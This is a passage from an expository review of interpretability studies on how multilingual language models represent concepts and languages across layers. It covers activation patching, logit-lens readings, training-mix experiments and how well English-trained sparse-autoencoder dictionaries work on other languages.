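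Körner and colleagues also had native speakers examine the outputs, and some of the gains turned out not to be better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model could choose "avocado" without the patch, but with it the model wrote "attorney", the expected answer, because other languages use different words for the two meanings. The patch also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English when the right answer was "tower". This is what one would expect of a shared concept. However, averaging keeps what the languages have in common and weakens whatever only one of them has, so this method can't show how a model represents a concept that exists in only one language. Dumas and colleagues say that they did not test such concepts. For the least frequent nouns, translating from French or Spanish into English also produced more errors with the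 patch than without it.

Translation quality also counts against separate mappings for each language pair. If a model had them, it should translate some pairs much better or worse than its ability in the two languages would predict. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) measured translation quality between many pairs of languages and tried to predict it from one number for the source language and one for the target. These numbers explained 93% of the variance for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B, which leaves little for effects specific to a pair.

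### The shared concept could still be close to English

English may still play a part even though none of the five averaged prompts contained it. If the model converts the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" into something very close to the English word, the five vectors would share an English-like component, and averaging would preserve it. The experiment therefore rules out separate processing, at least for common nouns, but doesn't distinguish between an English pivot, an English-biased concept space and a language-neutral one.

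Körner and colleagues compared patching in activations averaged over non-English languages with patching in activations from a prompt where the model simply copies an English word. If the shared concept lay close to English, the English patch should work best for every output language. Early in EuroLLM's training, it did work best for English output. For Chinese and Russian output, it was no better than the non-English average and sometimes worse, even though half of the training text was English for most of training.

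This is some evidence against a concept space centred on English. But the English patch came from a single kind of prompt, while the non-English patch was an average over dozens of language pairs. Averaging reduces noise, so the non-English patch had an advantage unrelated to whether the space is centred on English.

### Patching whole sentences

Translating a single noun is easy. *Language Defaults Before Content* applies patching to sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. The model might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English, for example, but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector of the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. They did this only when the model generated its first token, so any lasting change in the translation had to come from that one edit.

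A patch like this could transfer the content of the sentence or just a general signal, such as which language to write in. To tell these apart, the researchers used four kinds of donor vector. The matched donor came from the successful translation of the same sentence, and the shuffled donor from that of a different sentence. The mean donor was the average over successful runs, rescaled to a normal length. The fourth donor was the failing run's own vector plus the difference found by subtracting the average failing vector from the average successful one. Only the matched donor carries the content of the sentence, so an effect that all four produce can't be due to content.

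In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the first effect is a switch to English. The researchers scored the outputs from 0 to 100 by their overlap with an English reference translation. When the successful run had translated into English, patches at layer 15 raised the score by 6 to 8 points and patches at layer 16 raised it by 28 to 32 points. All four donors had about the same effect, and the matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points at layer 16. Depending on the language pair, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English.

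Content takes effect one layer later. To isolate this effect, the researchers used cases where both runs translated into the same language, so the language could not switch. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made it worse by 2.4.

The same layer stands out much more clearly in a reading test. The researchers took 943 multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and patched activations from the correct run into the wrong one. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 0.25, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

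Switching to a language other than English mostly required a patch at layers 22–24 and worked less often. Donors that called for Chinese instead of Khmer changed the language of up to 44% of outputs. The figure was 12% for Swedish instead of Nynorsk and 8% for Russian instead of Ukrainian.

The researchers found the same sequence in two other models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
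| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final language, if not English | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, matched donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, shuffled donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In Llama, the switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13, so it is harder to separate from the arrival of content.

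### Does the language or the content come first?

In this sequence, a non-English output language is determined after the content, but in the experiment with the book and the lemon, Italian was determined as the output language before the concept was.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) agrees with the earlier result, using prompts that also differ in word order. One asks for the French translation of "the green car", which puts the noun first ("voiture verte"). The other asks for the Dutch translation of "the red chair", which puts the adjective first ("rode stoel"). The first word after the article therefore shows the word order, the language and the content. In Llama 3 8B, patching activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one before layer 14 left the answer at "voiture". From layer 14 the model wrote "verte", from layer 17 "groene" (Dutch for "green") and from layer 19 "rode".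 Across three models and three kinds of phrase, the word order changed first, then the language, then the content in eight of the nine combinations, though the effect on word order alone was usually small.

The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement. Swedish and Nynorsk are so similar that a model might separate them only in its last layers, whereas Italian and Chinese have little in common. But Chinese and Khmer are also very different, and the switch between them came late too. The studies also used different models and prompts, and *Language Defaults Before Content* deliberately used translations the model does badly, so it is unclear which difference matters.

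A study of factual knowledge seems to add a third order. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied activations at the last token of English statements into statements in other languages. Each statement has a subject (France), a relation (the capital of) and an object for the model to supply (Paris). Suppose the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the target prompt asks in Spanish for the official language of France. In the middle layers, patches of this kind often produced answers like "París", with the relation from the English prompt and the spelling from the Spanish one, because the relation had reached the last token before the language had.

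At slightly later layers, if the target prompt asks in Spanish for the capital of Germany, a patch tends to give "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín". The vector now contains the relation and the language, but the model still takes the country from the target prompt. The vector contains the answer itself only at later layers. Fierro and colleagues found this order in XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text in the same way as Llama. In mT5, which reads the prompt with a separate network, the relation and the language appeared in the vector at about the same layers.

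Dumas and colleagues found that the language comes before the concept, and Fierro and colleagues found that the relation comes first, then the language, then the object. These results are compatible, although both teams describe them as opposite. Dumas and colleagues used translation prompts, where the relation is always "translate this word", so patching between two of them can't show when the relation arrives. What they call the concept corresponds to the object in a factual statement, so both studies found that the answer comes after the language.

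### In what sense is English the default?

*Language Defaults Before Content* shows that a request for English takes effect at layer 16, several layers earlier than a request for most other languages. The paper calls this early switch an English default, but every donor activation behind it came from a prompt that asked for English. The experiment therefore didn't test what the model does by default, when the prompt doesn't request a language.

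This difference in timing still suggests that the model has a default language, since a model that treated all languages alike would presumably respond to every request at about the same depth. The lens readings from the same study also suggest a default, because English function words appeared even before the model produced Nynorsk. But the failing translations were often into languages that the model writes badly, such as Khmer and Kashmiri, and these may be easy to displace. A more direct test would be to remove the language request from the vector without replacing it, and see which language the model writes.

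In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's computation into features, then traced how these features influenced one another to produce the answer. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the prompt's language and helped select "large", "grand" or "大". The researchers classed 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

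Researchers tested the model's circuit for giving the opposite of "small" by swapping its parts. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". In both cases the new features came from an English prompt. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These swaps are more direct evidence than averaging for a shared concept with a separate language component, because the researchers changed each part by itself. However, the synonym swap required setting the new features to six times their normal activation.

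To see whether such sharing is common, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers and small near the input and output. It was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

English still had a special role in the circuit, as the shared features for largeness had a stronger direct effect on the English output words than on the French or Chinese ones. Other languages depended more on additional features, such as one for writing "large" in Chinese. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output. On this account, the bias towards English lies in how the model turns concepts into words, not necessarily in the concepts themselves.

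### Can dictionary features reproduce these effects?

For anyone who relies on a dictionary, it matters whether the signals that patching reveals also show up as features. *Language Defaults Before Content* tested this with Gemma Scope 2, using dictionaries of up to 262,000 features. The researchers measured how faithfully a dictionary rebuilds an activation x as

1 − ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖

For Gemma, this was between 0.90 and 0.96, which is good. The researchers then picked out features associated with each language, checked by hand that the features matched it, and tried to switch the output to English by adding the English features, removing the other language's features, or both. Patching whole activations turned 76–97% of the outputs into English. With the feature-based patches, only 0–5% of outputs were in English, the same as with no intervention. Using up to 100 features or four times the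 strength made no difference.

The dictionary captures the switch especially poorly at the layers where it happens. The researchers took the direction that separates successful runs from failing ones and measured how much of it they could rebuild from the 50 most relevant features. They could rebuild 80% at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. A reconstruction can therefore be more than 90% faithful overall and still miss much of a direction that determines the output language, because the overall measure weights each part of the activation by its size, not its effect.

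The dictionary did better with content. The researchers divided the features in each donor into those active in at least 90% of runs and those specific to the sentence. Removing the sentence-specific features improved the switch to English at layer 16 but made the translations worse from layer 17 onwards. So the dictionary captures some of the content, and these features start to matter at layer 17, where patching first transfers that content.

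For the other two models, the dictionary reconstructions were only 0.45–0.73 faithful (Qwen) and 0.26–0.55 faithful (Llama). In Qwen, feature patches again failed to switch the output to English. The researchers did not run the test on Llama because they considered its reconstructions too poor. A failure with such dictionaries may reflect their quality more than how the model represents language.

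A single feature is enough for negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differ only by a negation. They used these pairs to compute a steering direction for negation in each language. Adding this direction while the model translates should turn "He is happy" into "He is not happy", and subtracting it should do the reverse.

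The negation direction from English worked in all four languages and all six models, adding a negation in 48–100% of cases and removing one in 77–99%. Random directions typically had no effect. The directions from different languages were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. They also captured negation expressed without the word "not". In 68% of the 44 cases where a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", subtracting the direction reversed the meaning.

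Nguyen and colleagues then looked for dictionary features that have the same effect, using English examples to choose one feature for each of three models. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, that feature added or removed negation in at least 91% of cases in each of the four languages. It also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the researchers had not used to find it. The feature for Llama-3.1-8B removed only 57% of negations in Vietnamese, possibly because it fired less often on Vietnamese text.

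Most of these tests involved translation into English, so they alone can't rule out an English pivot. But the Gemma feature fires on the negation markers of all four languages at layer 4, long before English words appear in the lens. The model evidently detects what these markers have in common before anything that looks like a translation into English.

Negation is also among the most common concepts in English text, so every dictionary has had many chances to learn it. The result shows that a feature found in English can work in many languages, but not that a dictionary will have a feature for every concept. The switch to English shows that a dictionary can also miss a signal with a large effect on the output, so someone reading the features of a Thai conversation might see every negation but not the reason the model changes language.

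### Why the lens shows English when the concept is shared

The logit lens skips the layers after the one it reads, so it picks up only an activation's direct effect on the output words. Patching lets the remaining layers run, so it also picks up effects that pass through them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features shared across languages have a strong direct effect on English words and affect words in other languages more through additional features. If Llama works in a similar way, the lens will show "flower" in the middle layers whether the model goes on to write "flower", "fiore" or "花". The lens would show the English word because the shared concept affects it most directly, and the model need not use that word as a step towards the other languages.

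*Separating Syntax from Language* used both methods on the same prompts. When Llama 3 8B translates the German for "the red apple" into French, the lens shows English words in the middle layers, but in French order, with "apple" before "red" (as in "pomme rouge"). This is evidence against the model composing an English phrase and then translating it, although it could still go through English one word at a time.

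The same study included mGPT, a smaller model whose training text had no dominant language. The lens showed no English in mGPT's middle layers, yet patching changed the language before the content, as it did in Llama. A model can evidently translate in these stages without going through English, so the English words in Llama's middle layers probably reflect the text it was trained on.

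## Does the answer depend on the languages the model was trained on?

Most of the evidence for English in the middle layers comes from models like Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. The high share of English may fully explain the finding. Alternatively, any model that handles several languages might develop a common internal form, whatever languages it was trained on. Comparing existing models can't easily separate these explanations, because models from different developers also differ in size, tokenizer and design. A cleaner test is to train models from scratch and vary only the languages in the training text.

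### Varying the share of English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* studies models trained on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Its main models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. One further model learned from those four languages alone. Every model used the same tokenizer, which the researchers built from equal amounts of text in the five languages. This removes much of the advantage that English usually has in tokenization.

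The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. This tool is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict what each layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes every token separately) adds to the residual stream. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones, which lets researchers trace how features influence each other through the model.

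To measure how far languages share features, the researchers counted the passages in each language on which a feature fired. They turned the counts into shares p_l, one for each language l, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ p_l log p_l

H ranges from 0, for a feature that fires in only one language, to 1, for a feature that fires equally often in all five. The transcoders were trained on equal amounts of each language so that most of the features would not go to the dominant language.

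In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Shared features in the middle layers therefore don't require English or a dominant language in the training data. The study's term for this shared stage, "pivot language", is confusing because the stage doesn't belong to any language.

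Near the output, the models rely on a few features that fire on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. When the researchers switched these features off for one language and on for another, the word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but it usually became the top prediction only after further changes. Dominant languages had fewer such features than the others. The researchers suggest that English is the default output and depends less on such features, as Anthropic's researchers had concluded for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

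As the share of English in the training data grew, the overlap between English features and those of the other four languages rose from 77% to 84%. Those four overlapped even more with one another, at 89%. Models seem to share features between languages whatever the training mix, but the mix seems to determine how much the other languages overlap with English.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is limited. The entropy score shows whether a feature fires in several languages. It doesn't show whether the feature's direction lies near English words, so it can't distinguish a neutral concept space from one biased toward English. English also kept an advantage when all five languages had equal shares of the training data. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to the tokenizer, which still broke many Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers had to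 reassemble.

### Models with two strong languages

In larger models trained on other language mixes, the logit lens finds different words. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a Chinese-dominant model, were closer to Chinese words than to English ones, even when the input sentences were in English.

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of three models trained on different amounts of Japanese, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The test set had 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, and the researchers avoided words that Chinese and Japanese write with the same characters. Many of the words take several tokens, so they calculated each word's probability by multiplying the lens probabilities of its tokens, giving the model the correct earlier tokens each time.

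| Model | Training text | Middle layers when completing Japanese text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 100 billion tokens that were 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese, with almost no English |

Swallow was built from Llama-2, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens, so Japanese makes up only about 4% of Swallow's total training text. That was enough to make Japanese appear in the middle layers, perhaps because the Japanese text came last. A language's overall share of the training text is evidently a poor guide to which language the lens will show.

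The internal language also depended on the task. When LLM-jp wrote Chinese, the lens gave Japanese words a higher probability than English ones, but when it wrote French, English words were more probable. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two internal languages favours the one closer to the output language. Swallow was an exception, since Japanese was more probable when it translated Chinese into French.

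*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. It found that models adapted from an English-centred one still mostly used English in their middle layers, with some of the new language. Models that learned two languages from the start mainly used the specialised one when completing text in it. This group includes Jais, whose training text was 59% English and only 29% Arabic. The French model Lucie sometimes favoured English words, but many of those are also French words, so its result is hard to interpret.

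The follow-up also tested whether the internal language affects what a model answers. The researchers wrote 49 questions about "our country" without naming the country. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp answered "Japanese" and reached that answer in much earlier layers. Across the questions, Llama-2 favoured the American answer, in English, from its middle layers until near the last layer. When the questions were in English, all three models favoured American answers.

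An English pivot could explain Llama-2's mistake if translating the question into English lost the hint that the speaker was Japanese. But the mistake could also come from the training data, which contained far more about the United States than about Japan. The test can't separate these causes because the American answer was always in English and the Japanese answer was always in Japanese.

These results all come from the logit lens, but one from the 2024 study also bears on the underlying activations. As the readings changed from the internal language to the output language, only a few of the activation's dimensions changed, and those were closely tied to language. This fits a concept shared across languages with a separate language component, whichever language supplies the nearest word.

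### A model built for 23 languages

If English leads only because it dominates the training text, its lead should shrink in a model trained on a balanced mix of languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* by comparing the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 with Llama 3.1, whose training text was about 8% multilingual, and with a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. They gave the models 54 word-translation tasks and used the logit lens to track the probability of the answer in each of 13 languages.

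When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages had noticeable probability at layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama 3.1 showed English through most of its layers and Chinese only at the end, while the Chinese-adapted model showed mainly Chinese. The researchers report that Aya-23's pattern differed significantly from Llama's in 8 of the 13 languages, although they list only 7.

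English still led in Aya-23, which may mean that a balanced training mix does not remove the bias. Cohere, the model's developer, has not published the mix, so outsiders cannot check how balanced it is. English was also the source language in this example, so some of the English may have carried over from the prompt. Schut and colleagues avoided that problem by having models write freely, and Aya-23 again relied least on English when writing Mandarin. Broader training seems to weaken the English lead without removing it.

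The output language mattered more than the input language. It significantly affected the lens readings for 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language did so for 7. This fits poorly with a strict English pivot, in which the middle layers should look much the same whether the model is translating into Chinese or Italian.

*LinguaMap* (2026) found a larger contrast between two other models on multiple-choice exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The middle layers of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured English, while those of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, did not. Multilingual models therefore don't always favour English, but even one from a Chinese developer can.

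### Do two well-learned languages drift apart?

Most of this evidence suggests that languages share a space and that the training mix shifts its centre. The strongest evidence against a single shared space comes from researchers at Fudan University, who compared a Qwen model that is proficient in both Chinese and English with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained mostly on English. They found that the two languages diverge in the middle layers when the model is proficient in both. If so, Chinese might look close to English in Llama-2 only because the model's Chinese is weak, and better training would give each language its own space.

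This comparison doesn't establish that training languages caused the divergence, because Qwen and Phi-2 also differ in architecture and in the content of their training text. Phi-2 is also a poor baseline for how a model handles Chinese, because its Chinese is so limited. Finally, the comparison covers only one pair of languages, which may not be typical.

Divergence between activations also doesn't show that the concepts are separate. Suppose that each activation is a concept part plus a language part, as in the equation that Dumas and colleagues proposed. Suppose too that the concept part is identical for "flower" and "花", and that the two language parts are at right angles to it and to each other. If both language parts have the same length, the cosine similarity of the two activations is

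cos = ‖z_concept‖² / (‖z_concept‖² + ‖z_language‖²)

When the language part is half as long as the concept part, the similarity is 0.8. When they are equally long, it falls to 0.5, although the concept hasn't changed. A model that writes good Chinese may simply have a longer language part for Chinese.

Other work on pairs of well-learned languages finds that their representations converge. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) used matched Chinese and English problems about cause and effect. Models distributed their attention differently in the two languages, but the hidden representations for the two languages were very similar when the models reasoned correctly. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow English–Japanese models through training. The models first learned the two languages separately and then gradually aligned them, mostly in the middle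 layers, and larger models aligned them more. This is the opposite of the order one would expect if good training drove languages apart.

However, a space that languages share isn't necessarily neutral between them. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training method.

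Separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems, so the researchers first rotated one model's space to best match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. "Wedding dress", for instance, might lie nearer to red in a model also trained on Chinese. For each contrast, they averaged the two models' difference in position over all the concepts, then subtracted the average difference between English-only models started from different random seeds.

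The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions). In some conditions the two models had seen equal amounts of English, and in others they had trained for equally long. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where models share the most between languages. A shared space whose layout depends on the languages in it explains this result better than separate processing does. If English had its own machinery, training on a second language would change it little.

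The experiment does not show that cultural associations cause the shifts. It had no comparison in which an English-only model received extra training on something other than a human language, such as code, so part of the shift may come from learning any additional material alongside English. The models were tiny by current standards and learned from only about 100 million tokens. At that scale, a second language may disrupt what a model learns about English more than it would in a large model.

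### Models that know only one language

Training a separate model on each language prevents one language from influencing another. If the models still arrange concepts similarly, the similarity must come from the texts or from the world they describe.

Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed testing this with dictionaries. They would use Goldfish, a collection of small models that each learned one of 350 languages, and train a separate dictionary on every layer of each model. They would then run translations of the same sentences through two models and record when each feature fires. An algorithm would pair the features one to one so that the total correlation between partners is as high as possible. With K features in each dictionary, the alignment score is the average correlation over the pairs M:

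Align = (1/K) Σ C_ij, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

Here C_ij is the correlation between feature i in one model and feature j in the other. Zhou and Salhan expected to find features for punctuation and numerals in every language. Their three-page paper is a research plan with no results, so it is not yet evidence that dictionary features match across languages. The method would also pair every feature with one in the other model, even if the other language lacks that concept, and the average could be high even if many matches were bad.

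Zhou, Salhan and colleagues later compared Goldfish models for nine languages without using dictionaries, in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026). English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text. The similarity measure they used ignores rotation and is high when sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. On translated sentences, it averaged 0.78 over the 36 language pairs, against 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. Similarity was higher for languages with similar grammar and grew with the amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups, with about a billion parameters each, averaged 0.71, against 0.18 with shuffled sentences.

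The researchers then looked for a rotation W that maps one model's activations X onto another's activations Y:

W* = argmin ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on the right allows W to rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible mappings did worse on this test, which suggests that the angles between sentences are similar in the two models.

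Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could use the rotated activations by patching them from an English model into a German one. While the German model completed a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its vector for that country with the English model's rotated vector for another. This raised the probability of the new country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for vectors from the German model itself and about half for random vectors. The rotated vectors worked less often in French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, with a low of 66%.

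The paper describes this as flipping the German model's prediction, but its measure counts any rise in the new answer's probability, even if the old answer remains the most probable. The result still shows that a model with almost no English in its training text can use a concept from an English model.

Reports differ on whether the rotation is necessary. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* also used Goldfish models and found that activations copied without any mapping steered the other model in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues found that patching in unmapped activations raised the right answer less often than random vectors did. Their result is easier to understand, because nothing forces two separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

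Models may also converge in how they handle grammar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied English and Chinese in multilingual and single-language models, and found evidence that the models use the same internal circuit for a grammatical process the two languages share.

### What to expect of current models

Current models most likely have a concept space biased toward English, with a weaker bias where the training mix is broader. Strong second languages can also compete with English as the nearest label for a concept. Shared features appear in so many different training mixes that separate processing for each language seems unlikely. They also appear in models trained without English, which is hard to reconcile with a strict English pivot. A fully neutral space is possible in principle, and BLOOM may come close, but the Qwen model in *LinguaMap* still favoured English in its middle layers.

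Recent Qwen models also seem to keep language partly separate from content. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the difference between a word and its translation tends to point in a consistent direction for each pair of languages. The pattern was clear for English and French but weaker for Dutch and Swedish, which are closely related.

The results on sharing probably carry over from small models to large ones. The transcoder study found no rise in sharing in the middle layers of a 4-layer model, but it did find one in a 12-layer model and in Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters. More training text made single-language models more alike, and larger bilingual models aligned their languages more. Anthropic also found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

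It is much harder to predict from small experiments how strongly a particular model leans towards English. Judging by Swallow, the order of training can matter as much as the amount of text, and developers often don't publish the language mix. For example, Wu and colleagues call Baichuan-2 Chinese-dominant, while Zhong and colleagues list it as balanced and note that its developers haven't disclosed the proportions.

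The evidence for sharing also comes mostly from words and sentences that can be translated into every language tested, so it doesn't show where a model represents a concept that only one language has.

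## Do dictionaries trained mostly on English work on other languages?

Several widely used dictionaries were trained mostly on English. They include the ones that Brinkmann and colleagues trained for Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and Gemma Scope, an earlier set for Google's Gemma 2 models. Researchers have run them on more than twenty other languages, and they work better than their training text would suggest. But most of the evidence concerns things that appear in nearly every sentence, such as plurals or which language the text is in.

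### How well does a dictionary rebuild other languages?

One simple test is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Brinkmann and colleagues did this with their Llama-3-8B dictionary, which works on the residual stream at layer 16, the middle of the model. They measured the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_reconstructed − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

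Each L is the model's average prediction error on a text, so lower is better. L_original is the error of the unmodified model, L_reconstructed is the error when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the error when the activations are set to zero. As with the GPT-4 dictionary's score, 1 means the reconstructions add no error, and 0 means they add as much as zeroing the activations.

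| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

Brinkmann and colleagues say these scores confirm that the dictionary reconstructs other languages effectively. I agree for French and Indonesian, but for Chinese the dictionary fails to recover 19% of the loss, about two and a half times as much as for English. The alphabet doesn't explain the ranking, since Finnish and Turkish use Latin letters and still score below Japanese. Finnish and Turkish build long words out of many suffixes, which may partly explain their lower scores.

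The scores are not perfectly comparable because they measure the dictionary's damage relative to the damage from zeroing the activations, which differs between languages. If zeroing did less damage in Chinese than in English, the same damage from the dictionary would look worse in Chinese. But to explain the whole gap, zeroing would have to do two and a half times as much damage in English as in Chinese, which seems unlikely. A larger problem is that the score averages over all tokens, so a dictionary could miss a rare Chinese concept completely and barely change the score. The table also can't show how much of the Chinese shortfall comes from the dictionary's training text. Measuring that would require a matched dictionary trained on more languages.

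### The same features for grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues also examined whether the same features represent the same grammatical concepts in different languages. They took sentences in 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammar of each word. They kept only concepts marked in at least six of the languages, such as number, gender and tense. For each concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept in the model's activations.

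They then estimated how much each feature influences the probe's output, m:

effect of feature i ≈ (∂m/∂f_i) × (change in f_i)

The change is the difference in the feature's value between an input that has the concept and one that lacks it. For each language, the researchers kept the 32 features with the largest effects and compared the lists. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. It reached 50% for some concepts, which means the two lists shared about 21 of their 32 features. The dictionary has roughly 33,000 features, so two random lists would almost never share even one. A single feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

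The probes depend heavily on these shared features. For Llama 3, removing every feature that was on the list for at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages cut it to 64%.

This result is also evidence about the dictionary's coverage. The probes were trained on the whole activation, including the part that the dictionary can't rebuild. If Brinkmann and colleagues left that part in place, as they did in their steering experiments, it evidently lacked grammatical information that the probes could use once the features were removed. But removing many features at once produces activations unlike any the probes were trained on, and that alone could push their accuracy toward chance.

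The steering experiments used translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, the researchers chose one shared feature and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model wrote the translation. This often changed a verb from present to past tense, or a pronoun from masculine to feminine, and seldom changed other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough, and extreme values sometimes made the model write nonsense.

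Overlap was about the same in Llama 3 and the more multilingual Aya 23. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a large, mostly English collection of text learns grammatical abstractions as general as those of a model trained on a balanced collection. But both dictionaries were trained on the same mostly English text, which weakens the comparison. If Aya had mechanisms for Turkish that Llama lacks, a dictionary trained on few Turkish examples might not have features for them, and the two models would look alike.

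### Features that mark a language

A dictionary also needs features for what sets languages apart. Deng and colleagues searched for them in Gemma Scope and in dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. None of these dictionaries had been trained on curated multilingual text. The researchers ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through the models and gave each feature a score for each language:

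ν = (mean activation in this language) − (average of its mean activations in the other nine)

The sentences have the same content in every language, so a feature for a topic should score near zero, while a feature for Chinese scores high on Chinese. For most languages, one feature scored well above the rest. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 fired strongly on Chinese and very little on anything else.

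These features respond to context as well as to individual words. When a French or Korean noun came after the start of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature fired more strongly on the noun than when it stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language fired less strongly. The effect was larger for French nouns, and French is more similar to Spanish than Korean is.

To test whether the model uses these features, Deng and colleagues removed a feature's direction from the activation:

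x′ = x − d̂(d̂ · x)

Here d̂ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing this direction changes the model's own activation, not just the dictionary's reconstruction of it, so any damage shows that the model relies on that direction. Removing a language's top two directions caused the damage mentioned earlier, which was mostly limited to that language. French was a partial exception. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, its second feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and removing the French directions damaged Spanish too. A feature that looks specific to one language may therefore belong to a group of related languages.

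### Hindi, Thai and Korean features without Hindi, Thai or Korean training text

The best natural test is a dictionary trained on a few known languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had trained for Llama 3.2 1B in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. The training text was 74% English, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian. Ten of the 15 languages they tested, including Hindi, Thai and Korean, were not among the training languages. Each of the model's 16 layers had its own dictionary, which reconstructed the output of the layer's feed-forward network instead of the residual stream.

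A feature counted as specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text samples in that language, and fired less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 met these criteria. All ten languages missing from the training mix had such features.

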